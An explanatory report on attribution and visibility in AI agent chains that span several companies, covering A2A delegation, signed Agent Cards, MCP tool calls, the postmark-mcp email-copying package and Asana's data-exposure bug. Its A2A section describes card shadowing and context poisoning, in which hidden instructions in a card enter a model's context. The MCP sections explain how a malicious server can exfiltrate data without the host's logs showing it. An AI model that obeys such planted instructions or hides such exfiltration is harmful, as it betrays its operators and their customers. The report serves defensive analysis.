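# AI agent chains across company and vendor boundaries: what each party can see

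## How a transaction is divided among the companies that carry it out

An AI agent chain is a series of AI agents and software tools in which each passes work or data to the next. When one company runs the whole chain, it can usually find out what happened from its own records. But companies have begun to connect their agents to agents and tools run by other companies, and each company keeps its records private. The history of a transaction that involves several companies is therefore split among their records, and sometimes nobody can put it together.

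An agent here is a language model inside a software loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to advance its task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and then repeats these steps. A program that sends one question to a model and prints the answer has no loop and is not an agent under this framework.

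The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding software sends it the whole context each time. The context is all the text the model has available when it produces an output, including the prompt (the instructions that a company or user wrote), messages from other agents and the results that tools have returned. Anyone who wants to explain an agent's action afterwards needs the context as it stood when the agent acted. A log is one company's record of what its own system received, did and sent, and it can include every message even if the company discards the context.

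Several companies may be involved in providing a single agent. The operator runs the agent and is responsible for it. The operator may have bought the agent from a vendor, and the language model often comes from another company, the model provider.

Two open standards cover many of the connections between these systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, defines how an AI application calls a tool server, a program that offers agents tools or data such as a price lookup or a booking form. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), launched in April 2025, defines how one agent gives a task to another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), each agent posts a machine-readable card listing its abilities and address, so other agents can find it and give it work without a person arranging the handover. A2A is designed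 to keep the inner workings of the agent that receives the task private. Companies can also find agents and tool servers through marketplaces, which are online catalogues ranging from a model provider's own directory to public registries.

### An order for valve housings

In a hypothetical order, a pump manufacturer runs a purchasing agent on one provider's model, and its supplier runs a sales agent on another provider's model. The freight carrier has a tool server with functions for booking and tracking, but no agent.

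On 2 February an employee of the manufacturer asks its purchasing agent for 400 valve housings by Friday 20 March. The agent's context also holds the manufacturer's price ceiling and production plan. The purchasing agent sends the supplier's agent an order over A2A with a part number, a quantity, an address and a field named "deadline". The supplier's agent checks stock and margins, which the manufacturer never sees, and then calls the carrier's tool server over MCP to book a lorry. The call contains weights, addresses and a collection date. The server returns a booking number, and the supplier's agent sends the manufacturer an acceptance.

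| Company | Records it holds | Records it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The employee's request, its agent's context, the order it sent, the acceptance it received | The supplier's stock check and rules; the call to the carrier |
| Manufacturer's model provider | Text that the purchasing agent sent to the model, and the model's outputs, for as long as its terms allow | Everything on the supplier's side except the messages that came back |
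| Supplier | The order it received, its own agent's context, the booking call and the carrier's reply | The production plan behind the order |
| Supplier's model provider | Text that the sales agent sent to the model, and the model's outputs, for as long as its terms allow | Everything on the manufacturer's side except the order itself |
| Carrier | The booking call, the booking number, collection and delivery scans | The order and its deadline |

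Each row shows the part of the transaction that one company can reconstruct from its own records. None of these companies has been careless, and these partial views are enough for most orders.

The housings arrive on Monday 23 March, and the manufacturer has lost a weekend shift. Its purchasing agent had used "deadline" to mean the day the goods reach the factory, but the supplier's agent had used it to mean the day they leave the warehouse. All three companies' logs are correct. The manufacturer's log shows an order with a deadline of 20 March and an acceptance of that deadline. The supplier's log shows the same deadline and a dispatch on 20 March. The carrier's log shows a three-day service, collected on Friday and delivered on Monday as booked.

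Reid and colleagues give "deadline" as an example of a field that can carry different operational meanings on each side of an exchange. They call this condition semantic divergence, and they call the resulting failure silent because each agent acts consistently on its own interpretation. A fixed message format gives little protection against this failure, although it can catch missing information. In another of their examples, a free-text travel request leaves out the departure airport, and a booking agent guesses wrong. A form with named fields would have shown the gap and stopped the booking. In the parts order, the deadline field contains a valid date, so a form would not catch the problem.

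They propose an agreed vocabulary and an exchange of structured acknowledgements before either agent commits. An acknowledgement would help here only if it specified "arrives at the factory" or "leaves the warehouse", because repeating the word "deadline" would not reveal the mismatch. They also recommend a clause that fixes in advance how to settle such disputes, because otherwise each company can claim with equal justification that its agent acted correctly. Attribution, which means establishing which agent caused an outcome and which company or person is responsible for it, usually presumes a fault somewhere in the chain. In this order, the fault lies between two agents that understood "deadline" differently. A complete set of logs would prove the mismatch but would not settle whose meaning should have applied.

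### Several vendors, or several companies

People often call two different arrangements "cross-vendor". In one, a single customer uses agents from several vendors. Matthias Zieger of the software company Digital.ai, in TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, gives the example of a software team with planning, testing and security agents, possibly all from different vendors. Because the customer signs every contract, it can make access to logs a condition of purchase, require each vendor to attach the same identifier to the same job, and switch vendors if one refuses. Reid and colleagues accordingly treat a company and the vendor that runs its agent as jointly deploying one agent, over which the company keeps authority.

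Logs may not contain the answer even when a company has the right to demand them. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an assistant that uses three other agents to summarise a financial report and email the highlights. The logs may show that one service called another, but not whether anyone authorised the email agent to read the report. If the agents share a service account, their actions look identical in the log. The article was written by someone who is developing a protocol to fill this gap and so has an interest in its importance, but the problem it describes can arise even within one company. Zieger likewise calls agent identity across vendors an unsolved problem.

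The parts order is an example of the other arrangement, in which several independent companies take part and none controls the others. The manufacturer could require log access in its contract with the supplier. But it has no contract with the supplier's model provider or, in this example, with the carrier, which the supplier chose, so it can't directly require the same of them.

A company can move from the first arrangement to the second without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that a business may build a service agent for human customers and believe it governs the whole system. If a customer then sends their own agent to make a request, the system includes an agent the business does not control.

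### The Gradient Institute's three tiers

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent, and trust comes from knowing where each agent originated. Under *federated governance*, several organisations govern their own agents but join a shared framework, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which two national regulators handle routinely because an international body has set common rules. In *open environments*, there is no shared framework. Each side starts from distrust, and common rules apply only to those who have volunteered for them.

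The customer with three vendors is in the singular tier. The manufacturer and supplier would be in the federated tier if they traded under a standing agreement that covered their agents. If the supplier's agent had picked the carrier's tool server from a public registry, with no agreement in place, that link would resemble an open environment, and one order would span two tiers. An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, regardless of how capable they are.

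From the federated tier upward, the framework includes a condition called *cross-organisational opacity*, which has two parts. A company cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of the other side's agent, and each company's logs, identity systems and monitoring stay on its own side of the boundary and are not combined by default. The result can be a broken attribution chain, in which agents from different organisations interact and nobody can join the records that would show what happened. The framework treats this break as a gap in infrastructure that a shared framework could close, through measures such as common identities and signed records. It draws on published research and consultations with industry, and identifies where chains can break but does not estimate how often they do.

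### Whether anyone sees the whole

The table shows that no party sees the whole parts order, but only because the two agents run on models from different providers. If both used the same provider, it would receive the manufacturer's context, with its production plan for the weekend of 21 March, and the supplier's context, with a lorry that leaves on the 20th and takes three days. The provider would then have both meanings of "deadline", which neither trading company has. Reid and colleagues think such overlap is likely, since counterparties tend to use the same few commercial providers, and a company usually has no way of knowing which model the other side uses.

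A cloud host can be in a similar position. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer to run agents that communicate over A2A, so two trading partners may rent machines from the same firm. The operator of a shared marketplace may be in an even better position, because it sits between the participants and can watch the pattern of their dealings. Reid and colleagues rely on such an operator for several of their controls, and note that open environments have no such operator.

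Some of this wider view is already in use. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a dashboard for developers whose tool servers appear in Anthropic's directory, showing adoption, errors and response times across Claude products. To produce it, Anthropic must collect data across many customers' use of the same server. But the dashboard is for diagnosing a server's performance, and nobody could reconstruct an order for valve housings from it.

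One reason a provider's wider view may be of little use is that it may keep each customer's data under a separate account. The manufacturer's requests are then in one place and the supplier's in another, with nothing to mark them as parts of one order. To connect them, the provider's staff would have to search both customers' confidential text for matches, such as the same part number or address. The provider's promises to both customers may forbid that, and neither customer could ordinarily ask for the other's data.

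Data-retention terms also set a time limit. If the provider deletes inputs and outputs after thirty days, the text of an order placed on 2 February is gone by early March, more than two weeks before the housings miss their date. If a customer has negotiated for no retention, the provider has nothing to search even the next morning. The carrier's depot scans would reach a provider only if an agent asked for them. A shared provider may therefore hold most of a transaction's text for a while without knowing that it forms one transaction or being free to tell the parties.

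### Recorded, linked, obtained

To locate the trouble in any such case, it helps to ask whether anyone recorded the relevant fact, whether the separate records can be linked, and whether someone who needs the records can get them.

In the parts order, the companies recorded all the dates, but they may not have recorded the most important detail, which is what the supplier's agent meant by "deadline". Reid and colleagues suggest logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. That would help, although they caution in another context that an agent's written justification may not match the process that produced its output. The volume of records matters too. According to the panel of engineers in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, operators of ordinary cloud systems commonly keep only a sample of their records, whereas customers with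 agents want everything logged.

Linking the companies' records depends on identifiers. The manufacturer files the transaction under a purchase order number, the supplier under a sales order number and the carrier under a booking number. Only the supplier has seen all three. If it recorded which numbers belong together, an investigator can follow the order from end to end. Engineers call the joined entries a trace. Otherwise, the investigator must match dates, weights and addresses, which becomes guesswork once the supplier ships forty similar pallets a day.

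Obtaining the records depends on rights and goodwill. In this example, the manufacturer can press its supplier for them, but the carrier and the supplier's model provider have no obligation to it. Someone outside the transaction, such as an insurer or a person injured by a faulty pump, may also need the records.

An inquiry can fail because of any one of these points, even if it succeeds on the others. In O'Reilly's example, the compliance team works inside one company and can obtain every log, but nobody recorded the delegation the team needs to prove.

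### How common such chains are

The most frequently quoted figures measure interest in the protocols. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, and that its own directory listed over 950 tool servers. Automated builds often do the downloading, however, and many of the resulting connections are between a company's agent and its own database. The directory is better evidence of links between companies, since Anthropic says that millions of people use the listed servers every day, but these links connect an application to a tool.

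The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, up from about 50 a year earlier, though an organisation can support the standard without using it with anyone. The announcement also claims production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations, but does not name a customer. A similar figure, nearly 150, in an announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation refers to organisations joining that foundation.

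*We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 publicly deployed A2A cards, about one per 116,000 domains. The count leaves out agents that companies expose only to known partners. A manufacturer and its supplier would probably connect this way, so the count is a poor measure of private trade. It does suggest that the open network of agents discovering one another through public cards was still very small.

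The best-documented live use between companies is on Chinese phones. Tencent's WeChat, a messaging and payments app, now accepts commands from the assistants that phone makers build into their devices. Chang (2026), in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent*, names Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo among the makers due to support it. Tencent's customer service told reporters that the phone maker's assistant sends an instruction, WeChat carries it out and returns the result, and the process requires two authorisations (华尔街见闻, *腾讯客服：微信正与华为、小米等多家手机厂商合作推出A2A助手功能*). The feature was live on Honor phones in June 2026, and an unnamed source said that half of Honor's active devices supported it. So far it covers messages and calls. Nothing in that description requires a language model on WeChat's side, so WeChat may be closer to a tool than to an agent here.

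The companies in this arrangement also bargain over records. An earlier version of the feature ended because phone makers would not give users' raw voice recordings and voiceprints to WeChat, according to *騰訊攜手機業升級AI功能 外界推測為自研智慧助理鋪路* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, which quotes an insider saying that WeChat has now given way. The article also reports that there is no standard for which data flows back to whom, and that companies settle this deal by deal. In shopping, The Standard's *Tencent, JD.com to deepen AI Agent cooperation, mainland media reports* describes users of Huawei, Oppo and Honor phones sending requests through the phone's agent to the retailer JD.com's agent, which is closer to a true chain of agents.

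Evidence from business-to-business trade is thinner. Google Cloud says that Tyson Foods and Gordon Food Service are "pioneering" A2A systems whose agents exchange product data and sales leads, but it is selling the technology and gives no volumes. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms. These companies had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, even internally. A consultant told TechTarget that his firm used MCP heavily but had hardly used A2A so far. The engineers on the Agentic AI Foundation's panel in October 2026 still described most enterprises as experimenting, though some organisations reported running fully agentic applications at scale.

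Purchasing, the setting of the invented order, is already partly automated. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate within set limits, while humans negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues regard an agent on the supplier's side as "a near-term extension of a working system".

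## The Agent2Agent protocol: delegation without access to the other agent's workings

In the order for valve housings, the manufacturer's agent and the supplier's agent communicated over A2A, and the protocol's design determined much of what each company could see of the other. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a developers' guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that A2A assumes the agent on the other end is opaque. The delegating agent receives a description of the other agent, an identifier for the job and progress reports, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

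### From Google to a shared foundation

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after its launch. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members of the project. In August 2025 IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, a rival standard, merged into A2A. Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed on 12 March 2026.

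On 17 August 2026 the project moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. A technical steering committee guides the protocol, and Microsoft (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Google among the companies represented on it, so Google no longer decides alone what agents must disclose to each other. Version 1.0 renamed so many fields that most guides from 2025 are now wrong in their details, but the protocol still assumes that agents cannot see each other's internal workings.

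### The parts order, step by step

If the parts order ran under version 1.0, the purchasing agent would first fetch the supplier's Agent Card, a file that normally sits at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the version 1 definitions, lists the card's required fields: a name, a description, a version number, the addresses where the agent accepts requests, the protocol features it supports, the formats it handles and its skills. A skill is an entry such as "order pump castings", with a description, tags and perhaps example requests. The card can also name the company that provides the agent.

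The card has no field for the language model, the prompt, the tools or any subcontractors. The supplier could mention its carrier in the free-text description, but the definitions don't require it to. It can also offer a fuller card to callers who have logged in, which might show regular customers a skill for express orders that the public card omits. This extended card has the same fields as the public one, so it also has no field for the model or subcontractors.

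The manufacturer's agent then has to authenticate using a login method that the card lists as accepted by the supplier, such as a secret key or a token from an identity service. The manufacturer has to obtain its credential outside A2A, for instance when the two companies open a trading account, and its agent attaches the credential to the header of every web request. Version 0.2.1 of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, from 2025, keeps identity information out of the messages. An archive of messages alone might therefore not show who sent them, so the supplier would need to store the caller's identity with each one. Even then, the credential may identify only the manufacturer's software and not the employee who asked for the housings.

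The manufacturer's agent sends the order as a Message. It gives the message an identifier and puts the content in one or more parts, which can hold text, a file, a link or structured data. A2A doesn't define terms such as "deadline" in that data, leaving their meaning to the two companies. The employee's request, the price ceiling and the production plan stay with the manufacturer unless its agent copies them into the message.

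A2A labels the sender of each message as either "user" or "agent". Someone reading the messages later could misunderstand "user", which means the side that made the request. A language model may have written a "user" message without any person seeing it. Messages also have no dedicated field for when they were sent, so each company depends on its own log for that.

The supplier's agent can answer a simple request with a message. For an order, it would more likely create a Task, which is A2A's unit of work. The supplier's server generates a task ID, and a context ID groups the task with related tasks and messages. ("Context" here refers to a conversation, not a model's context window.) Both companies receive both IDs, so they can match their records of the exchange.

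A task also has a state. It can be submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, or it can pause because the supplier's agent needs more input or an authorisation. The purchasing agent can check the state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the supplier an address to send them to. The stock check, the margin calculation and the call to the carrier would all happen while the manufacturer's screen showed "working". The supplier's agent can attach a comment to any state, but the definitions don't require one, even when the agent rejects the order.

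The result, here the acceptance, comes back as an artifact. An artifact has an identifier and content, and can have a name and a description, but it has no dedicated field for the steps or sources behind it. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, which predates version 1.0, a finished task can't restart. If the manufacturer changes the quantity after the acceptance, the change becomes a new task, and the record of the original order stays intact. A revised acceptance would be a new artifact, and the manufacturer would have to track which one was current.

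| Step | What crosses the boundary | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | The supplier's description of its agent: skills, addresses, accepted formats and login methods | The supplier's model, prompt, memory, tools and subcontractors |
| Authentication | A credential for the manufacturer or its software | The employee's identity and authority, unless the credential includes them |
| Message | Part number, quantity, address, deadline | The manufacturer's price ceiling, production plan, prompt and model |
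| Task | Task ID, context ID, state, optional comments | The supplier's plan, stock check, margins and call to the carrier |
| Artifact | The acceptance | The information and reasoning that led to it |

The manufacturer can ask for the task again weeks later, but the supplier's server may return fewer messages than requested, or may have lost the task. In the guide's second part, Ghumare warns that A2A's software kit stores tasks in memory by default, so they disappear when the program restarts. An operator who wants a lasting record has to connect a database.

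### When the supplier passes the work on

Suppose the supplier has no housings in stock, and its agent gives the job to the agent of a third company, a foundry. The supplier's agent is now the customer in a second A2A exchange. The foundry's server generates a new task ID, which the manufacturer never receives. The manufacturer sees the same card and the same task as before. The "working" status may last longer, and then the manufacturer sees an acceptance from the supplier.

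The foundry may know just as little about the manufacturer. Only the supplier receives both task IDs, and it may not have recorded that they belong together. The supplier's agent could copy the manufacturer's task ID into the free-form metadata of its message to the foundry, or the companies could adopt A2A's optional traceability extension. Both measures depend on the supplier's cooperation, so a supplier that wants to hide the foundry can leave them out.

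A pause for authorisation could reveal to the manufacturer that another party is involved. The foundry's agent might pause its task because it needs approval to use the manufacturer's technical drawings. If the supplier's agent can't give that approval itself, it can pause the manufacturer's task too and pass the request up. Ghumare describes such requests as chaining just as delegation does. The manufacturer would learn that its approval was needed, but the supplier's agent would write the explanation and could leave out the foundry's name. If the foundry needed no approval, there would be no such pause.

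Information passes down the chain more easily than it comes back up. If a company puts a password or access token in a message that the agents pass along, every agent in the chain can read it. Ghumare therefore advises companies to send credentials through a separate channel that the requesting agent controls. The drawings have no such protection, so the supplier's agent can forward them to the foundry, and A2A won't notify the manufacturer.

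The manufacturer can forbid undisclosed subcontracting in its contract with the supplier, but it needs evidence of a breach to enforce that clause, and A2A provides none by default. The manufacturer might find the foundry's mark on a casting, but a subcontractor that only analysed data or wrote text would leave no such mark.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

An attacker could try to divert the order by copying a trusted card and changing only the address, so that the purchasing agent sends its orders to the attacker. This attack is known as shadowing, and Ghumare attributes the description to a write-up by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

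Signed cards are A2A's defence. The supplier's software first rewrites the card in a standard form, with fixed rules for field order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same string of characters. It then uses a private key to compute a signature over that string, which it adds to the card. The manufacturer's software obtains the matching public key, rebuilds the string and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the address since the supplier signed the card.

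Card signing works only if both companies use it. The signature field is optional in the version 1 definitions. AG2's *Card Signing* describes a software framework in which developers must switch on signing and verification separately. If the manufacturer's software also accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can still remove the signature and change the address.

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed this exact card. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide explains that the signature protects the card's integrity, and that the customer must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The foundation's announcement therefore went too far in describing signed cards as a form of "cryptographic identity verification". An impostor could sign a false card with its own key and publish the matching public key on its own website, and the card would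 pass the signature check. To detect the impostor, the manufacturer must already know which key belongs to its supplier.

The signature also doesn't prove how the agent will behave. The supplier could replace the model, rewrite the prompt or start using the foundry without altering the card, and the signature would remain valid. The skills on the card are hard to test because A2A gives them no fixed meaning beyond their names, descriptions, tags and examples. The project has tools that check whether an agent follows the protocol, but an agent could pass them and still misread "deadline".

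A signed card can still be used in an attack. In context poisoning, the other attack that Ghumare takes from Palo Alto Networks, someone hides instructions in a card's descriptions or examples, and the customer's model reads them as part of its context. The signature is still valid if the card's publisher wrote those instructions.

The signature covers only the card. The version 1 definitions contain no signature field for messages, tasks or artifacts. If the manufacturer and the supplier later produced different versions of the order, the signed card would not show which was genuine.

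### Why A2A keeps agents opaque

The 2025 specification includes "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. This means agents rely on each other's declared capabilities and the messages they exchange, and need not reveal their reasoning, their plans or how their tools work. A supplier can still name its model and its foundry, and the dispute is over whether the protocol should require this.

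The first argument against such a requirement is that it could expose trade secrets. The supplier's prompt may contain its lowest acceptable price and its rules for sharing out scarce stock, and a manufacturer that could read the prompt would offer that price. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists intellectual property protection among the protocol's benefits. But A2A leaves out much more than pricing rules. The name of the model or the dispatch date would reveal little about the supplier's margins. The name of the foundry is more sensitive, since the manufacturer might go there directly for its next order, but the supplier could disclose that it uses a subcontractor without naming the foundry.

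*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, objects that A2A reveals too much because an Agent Card exposes all of an agent's capabilities at discovery. The extended card for logged-in callers partly addresses this objection.

IBM also claims that opacity helps protect data privacy. An agent's context can contain personal data about people who have nothing to do with the order, such as a contact at another customer, and sharing the whole context would expose that data. This is a good reason to keep contexts private, but it doesn't justify hiding which companies received the data. If the order names an employee as the delivery contact, that employee may want to know who now has their phone number. If the supplier has passed the order to a company the manufacturer doesn't know about, the manufacturer can't tell them.

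The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* argues that opacity fits the ordinary model in which one company's software sends requests to another's server. The supplier can protect its agent with the controls it already uses for its website. An attacker who took over the purchasing agent could send messages to the supplier's agent but would have no direct access to its memory or tools.

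The attacker's messages would still enter the context of the supplier's model and might cause it to misuse its tools on the attacker's behalf. Opacity also makes it harder for the manufacturer to notice tampering with the supplier's agent. Another weakness of the comparison with ordinary web services is that a conventional booking service runs code its operator can test in advance, whereas a language model may respond to the same request with different actions. A long run of successful orders is therefore weaker evidence that the next one will go well.

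A2A also assumes that different companies have built their agents in different ways. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, before A2A engineers had to write custom code for every pair of frameworks they wanted to connect. A2A standardises only what passes between agents. If it also exposed their memory and plans, every developer would have to adopt a common format for them. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that common protocols could also give companies more freedom to choose model providers by cost or performance.

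That is a strong reason not to standardise an agent's internal workings, but a weaker reason to leave out a few simple facts, such as the model's name or whether a subcontractor took part, because companies could report those whatever framework they used. A2A already allows optional extensions that could hold these facts, and a manufacturer could refuse to deal with suppliers that didn't offer such an extension. It would then have fewer suppliers to choose from, and few may support any given extension while a standard is new.

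### Disclosure after an incident

Much of the argument for opacity concerns normal work, when the supplier would have to open its records to every customer on every order. After a late delivery, it could open the record of a single order to one customer, or to an investigator bound to confidentiality, with prices and other customers' names blacked out. Differences between frameworks would also matter less, because a person could read the two logs side by side. The security risk would shrink less, because a prompt from March may still be in use in June and could help an attacker.

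For the valve housings, the manufacturer would want to see only the call that booked the lorry and whatever the supplier's agent had written about the deadline before making that call. A2A has no procedure for releasing either. The manufacturer can ask for the task's history, but this contains only the messages between the two agents. The extended card can give known customers more information about the agent in general, but nothing about a particular order.

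The companies would therefore have to agree in advance which records to keep, for how long, and which incidents entitle the other side to see them. Without an agreement, the supplier may have discarded its agent's context by the time the housings arrive late. If it has kept the context, the supplier, which may have to pay for the delay, can choose what to hand over, and the manufacturer can't easily distinguish a complete log from an edited one.

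Hidden subcontracting may never lead to an incident that gets the records examined. If the foundry's housings arrive on time and fit the pumps, the manufacturer has no reason to ask who made them. It might find out about the subcontractor only when a housing cracks years later, long after both companies have deleted their logs.

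## Tool servers: the postmark-mcp package that copied users' email

In the order for valve housings, the supplier's agent booked a lorry by calling the carrier's tool server over MCP. The supplier could see what its agent sent to the server and what came back, but not what the server did in between. In September 2025 a developer took advantage of this same lack of visibility to collect copies of other people's email through a tool server that still sent every message as requested.

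### The steps of an MCP call

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and tool servers. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. It contains a separate client to manage the connection to each tool server. A tool server can run as a program on the user's computer or as an online service at another company.

The client first requests the server's list of tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification in force at the time of the email theft, each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines the arguments it accepts. The carrier might list a tool named "book_collection", describe it as "Books a lorry to collect goods" and require a weight, two addresses and a date. The host puts this information into the model's context. The model usually has no other information about the tool, and it can't check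 the description against the server's code.

A tool can also have annotations, short labels that a host may use to decide when to ask the user for approval. One label marks a tool as read-only, meaning it changes nothing. But according to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, these labels are only hints, and hosts must distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. A dishonest developer could label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

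When the model chooses a tool, it writes the tool's name and the arguments, and the client sends them to the server. The server runs its code, which may search a database or contact other companies, and returns a result. According to a newsletter from TinyFish, a result contains content such as text or images, and can also include structured data and an error flag. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the agent continues with its task.

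| Part of the call | Host (here, the supplier's) | Server (here, the carrier's) |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the agent's instructions | Sees all of it | Sees only what the model copies into the arguments |
| Tool description and arguments | Sees both | Sees both |
| What the server's code does | Sees nothing | Can record every step |
| Result | Sees it | Sees it |
| Calls to other servers | Sees all of them | Sees none |

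The Model Context Protocol's design principles keep the full conversation with the host and give each server only the information it needs. In practice, this limit depends on what the model writes in the arguments of each tool call. If the carrier's tool has a free-text field for delivery notes, the model could fill it with details of the supplier's stock.

The host learns what the server did mainly from the result, which the server's own code produces. The carrier's server could book the lorry, send the supplier's customer addresses to a competitor and return a genuine booking number. The supplier could look up the number to confirm the booking, but this wouldn't reveal that the server had shared the addresses. The error flag wouldn't reveal it either, because the booking succeeded.

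### A copied package with one extra line

Postmark sends email, such as invoices and password resets, for other companies' software. It had written an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through Postmark. It had put the server's code on GitHub but had not published it on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages.

A developer with the username phanpak uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm on 15 September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The security company Koi, which exposed the package, found that he had copied the name and code from Postmark's version. Koi describes him as a software engineer in Paris with a history of legitimate projects, and The Hacker News counted 31 other packages under his account.

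The early versions only sent email. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy (BCC) of every message to an address the other recipients couldn't see. The address was on a domain that seemed to belong to another of the developer's side projects.

Koi's automated scanner flagged the new version, and Koi's researchers then read the code. They asked the developer to explain it, but he didn't reply, and he deleted the package from npm. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The next day the package appeared in a public database of malicious software as OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). Deleting the package from npm didn't remove it from computers where people had already installed it, so those installations could keep sending blind copies of email.

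Postmark said that it had no involvement with the package and that its service remained secure. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. It called the publisher a malicious actor. Koi speculates that the publisher may have had money trouble or received an outside offer, but nobody has established his motive.

Both companies say that the developer built trust over 15 harmless versions, and Koi warns of tools that stay legitimate "for months" before becoming malicious. But according to the dates in The Hacker News, the malicious version came only two days after the first upload. If those dates are right, users probably trusted the package more because of Postmark's name than because of its own record.

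### How many companies the package affected

Koi estimates that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The estimate starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that 20% of these, or 300 organisations, were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this a "guestimate", and only the download count was measured.

Even the download count is hard to interpret. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. That total and the figure of 1,500 a week can both be right if the package was online for little more than a week, but then the weekly figure was not a steady rate. Downloads also don't measure installations well, because automated mirrors and security scanners fetch new packages, and one developer may download the same package several times. Some people probably downloaded only the harmless versions. A scan reported in ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*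 found no other public package that depended on this one.

Koi also sells software that blocks such packages, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. Neither Koi nor Postmark names an affected company or gives a count of the emails copied. The number of affected organisations could be far below 300, and the published evidence doesn't support a firmer figure.

Postmark was in a better position to measure the damage because it could have searched its customers' sending records for the developer's address and counted the matches. Its statement doesn't mention such a search.

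### Who could have noticed the blind copy

A user who asked an assistant to email an invoice would have seen an accurate confirmation that the message had gone out, but not the blind copy. The customer who received the invoice couldn't see the blind copy either.

The agent's operator had a better chance of catching the change. Companies that installed the package ran the tool server on their own machines, so they operated both the agent and the server, though a stranger had written the server's code. They could have compared version 1.0.16 with the previous version before updating. But Koi warns that developers often install tool servers without telling their company's security team. Where that happened, the people who might have checked the code wouldn't have known it was there.

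The operator's record of the MCP call would not have shown the theft. The model supplied the email's recipient, subject and body, and the server added the blind copy afterwards, so the extra address appeared in neither the call's arguments nor an ordinary confirmation. The model provider received the same text as the host and would have missed the theft too.

Monitoring network traffic would probably have failed as well. The package sent its email through Postmark, as a legitimate version would have, and Postmark delivered the blind copy. The victim's computer did not need to contact the developer's domain, so a list of its connections would have looked normal.

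The registry, npm, had the code of every version and could have spotted the added line. It could also have noticed that a package with Postmark's name came from an account with no link to Postmark. That alone is weak evidence of fraud, since many honest developers name a package after the service it connects to. Marketplaces for agents have the same difficulty with malicious add-ons. Once someone had installed the package, npm could not see the emails it sent.

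Postmark received the hidden address with every message, because it had to deliver the copy. Because it could see requests from all its customers, it might also have noticed that unrelated companies had begun copying their email to the same address. But each request would have looked legitimate on its own. Companies often use blind copies to file outgoing email in an archive or a sales system, and the server sent these requests with the customers' own credentials.

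Koi and Postmark both told users to check their email logs, and an affected company could have traced the cause from there. The email log would show the extra address, while the host's log would show a call without it. The company could match the two entries by recipient and time, then find the line of code that added the address in the installed package. Victims could get this evidence without anyone's permission, but they had no reason to look for it until Koi published its report. The logs couldn't show whether the developer had read the emails or passed them on.

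### Asana's server exposed data without an attacker

Asana makes software for planning and tracking projects. On 1 May 2025 it released a tool server that let customers query their Asana data from AI applications. On 4 June it identified a bug that, according to its notice to customers, "could have potentially exposed certain information" to MCP users at other companies. The security company UpGuard (2025) writes that the bug appears to have been there since the release, nearly five weeks earlier.

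Asana took the server down and fixed the code. Lyons reports in The Register that it was offline from 5 to 17 June. Asana notified customers on 16 June, 12 days after it found the bug. In the meantime, its public status notices described the outage as maintenance, according to copies in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected, citing Asana's statement to BleepingComputer. UpGuard says Asana notified every customer that had someone using the server, so the 1,000 may include companies whose data never reached another company. UpGuard reports no sign that anyone viewed another customer's data.

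These accounts don't explain how Asana found the bug. Lyons notes that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. An editor commenting in SANS's security newsletter *NewsBites* (2025) attributes the exposure to incomplete access control, meaning that the server didn't fully check whether a user was entitled to the data it returned.

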